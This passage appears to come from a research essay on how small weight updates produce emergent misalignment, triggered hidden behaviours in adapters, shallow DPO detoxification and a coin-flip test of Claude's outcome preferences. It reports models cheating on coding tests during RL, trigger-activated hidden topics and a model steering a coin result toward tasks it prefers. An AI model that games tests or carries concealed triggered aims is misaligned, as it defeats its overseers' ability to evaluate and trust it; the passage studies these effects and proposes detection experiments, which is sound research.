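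A narrow adapter could use a = (0, 10), which gives 10 for medical questions and 0 for financial ones. But this vector's length is 10, compared with about 3.2 for the broad one, so the narrow solution needs a larger weight change to fit the training data equally well. The larger change has no benefit in training, because the data contain no financial questions on which the broad solution would be wrong. The example also fits the finding that misbehaviour fades as prompts become less similar to the training prompts.

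The size of the update can't be the whole explanation, though. Drake and Eberstadt penalised the norm of the update during full training on insecure code. Misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code. If small updates always favoured the broad solution, a strong enough penalty should have raised that rate. In another experiment, they pushed a seven-billion-parameter model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. They suggest that training overcompensated for the push. Whatever the reason, the final behaviour depended on how training adapted to the push as well as on its direction.

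The narrow solution exists, and extra training signals can make it more likely. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model close to a reference persona. In RL, the penalty cut the cheating rate from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

Which layers training changes also makes a difference. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers outside the training subject, p_out, follows the rate inside it, p_in, along

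Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Training on medical advice and testing on home repairs gave a slope β of 0.63 when they changed only the first three layers, and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. Suppose unsafe medical answers rise from 50% to 84%, which is one standard deviation, and unsafe repair answers start at 16%. They would then rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. Two updates that teach the same bad behaviour equally well can therefore differ in how far it spreads.

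### What DPO did to toxicity

Small changes can also suppress bad behaviour without removing what produces it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, less toxic. One can write the output of a feed-forward layer as

f(k₁ · x)v₁ + f(k₂ · x)v₂ + …,

where each k is an input pattern, each v is the output pattern it triggers, and f stays near zero unless the match is strong enough. Some of the v vectors promoted toxic words. After DPO, these vectors were practically unchanged, and so was every other part of the model, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its old value. The vectors could still elicit toxic text.

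DPO left the toxic vectors in place, but many tiny weight changes combined to shift the activations away from the inputs that trigger them. For example, if k · x used to be 0.3 and ten earlier layers each lower it by 0.04, it falls to −0.1 and the toxic vector hardly contributes.

Later work suggests that one fixed shift can't account for all of DPO's effects. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding the same direction to every activation, but notes that this can't represent behaviour that depends on context. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), adding one averaged vector lowered the loss on preference data from 6.99 to 5.39, but an adapter that could adjust its changes to the text did better.

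The old machinery survives, but Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest that emergent misalignment doesn't simply undo the bypass. All the fine-tuned chat models they tested moved back towards the base model by a similar amount, including those trained on secure code. Only the adapters trained on insecure code also moved towards the misalignment direction.

### Adapters with hidden behaviours

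Emergent misalignment is easy to notice with the right questions, but a small update can also add behaviour that ordinary questions rarely reveal. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained 4,760 sets of rank-one adapters. Each set made a model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, when the user's message contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the model answered like a normal assistant.

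They then trained another adapter, of rank 16, that makes a modified model describe its own hidden topic. They used 4,660 of the modifications for training and the other 100 for testing. The descriptions scored 4.76 for closeness to the true topic on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the prompts didn't include the trigger. When another model instead guessed the topic from a modified model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, the guesses scored only 1.38. The adapter also worked on kinds of trigger that weren't in its training data and on updates of higher rank. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, so the method is still far from being able to describe weight changes in general.

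Small updates can probably add conditional aims as well as conditional habits, such as a taste for basketball. The training examples for that taste came from a model prompted to play a fan of the topic, and one could probably use the same method to train in other prompted behaviour, including pursuing an outcome under certain conditions.

None of these experiments shows a model gaining new planning ability. Giving bad advice and mentioning goblins require no planning, and cheating on a coding test uses programming skill the model already has. When a trained model seems to pursue a goal, the simplest explanation is that it is applying planning ability from pretraining to a different aim.

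### The coin that lands the right way

In the coin-flip test in Marks and colleagues' essay, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's report of a coin toss. It favoured the result that led to its preferred task, which its base model usually did not do. In one version, the tasks were a question about dice and a program for poisoning a city's water supply. This is a different kind of evidence because nobody had trained the model to behave this way.

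The researchers combined five tasks that Claude prefers with five that it avoids, and tested each pair with the preferred task assigned to heads and then to tails. This rules out a simple preference for the word "heads". The contrast with the base model shows that the preference for certain tasks arose somewhere in post-training, even though that training concentrates on what the assistant writes and the preference appeared in the user's turn.

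Marks and colleagues suggest that, besides the Assistant's traits leaking into other text, the model may have learned to write stories in which events tend to go the way the Assistant would like. They also mention the shoggoth explanation, in which the network itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences.

The paper doesn't apply the router picture to this test, but the picture suggests another explanation. Post-training may have made the model more likely to write well-meaning users, who are less likely to go on to ask for something terrible. A simple mechanism for choosing characters would then make the coin more likely to land on the harmless side, even though no character wanted that result. However, training the assistant's answers creates little direct pressure to change how the model chooses users, which weakens this explanation.

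Further versions of the test could separate these explanations. If the model is only choosing well-meaning users, the preference should disappear when both tasks are harmless and the Assistant finds one dull. If the Assistant's traits are leaking, the preference should weaken when the assistant in the conversation has different tastes. If the network has preferences of its own, they might persist in a story with no assistant.

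The result is only slight evidence of planning. The model has to connect each side of the coin with the task that follows, but an aversion to text that leads towards harmful content would be enough for that. A longer chain of events would be a stronger test. For example, the coin could decide which of two people opens a box, and the task could depend on what that person is likely to do with the contents. If the model still favoured the side that led to the harmless task, even after the people's habits changed, it would have to be predicting consequences.

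### What would show new goal-directed computation

A convincing experiment would first have to distinguish an aim from a habit. Researchers could block the model's usual route to an outcome, or change the situation so that its usual action no longer produces that outcome. A model with an aim would then try another way to reach the outcome instead of repeating the same action out of habit.

The aim should also remain when the persona changes, as in the test proposed earlier for the selection view. Zhao and colleagues' design, which tests many training prompts against many others, is a good model for this. If the base model pursues the outcome in the same way when told to want it, the trained model may just be playing a familiar character more persistently.

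The aim should also depend causally on the update. Haseeb and Tahir's method of restoring parts of the original computation could show this if restoring certain parts removed the aim and restoring random parts of the same size did not. The model should still be able to plan for other goals after the aim is removed, since otherwise the researchers may only have damaged its ability to plan.

Passing all these tests would show that training had installed an aim, but not that it had built a new planner. To test for a new planner, researchers would have to compare how the base and trained models predict the consequences of each action, like the outcome o(a) in the toy planner. If the base model predicts them just as well and only the ranking of the actions has changed, the trained model is using the old planning for a new aim. If the trained model represents consequences that no prompting or sampling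 can get from the base model, and altering those representations changes what it does, the planning is at least partly new. A single rank-one adapter might pass every test except this last one.
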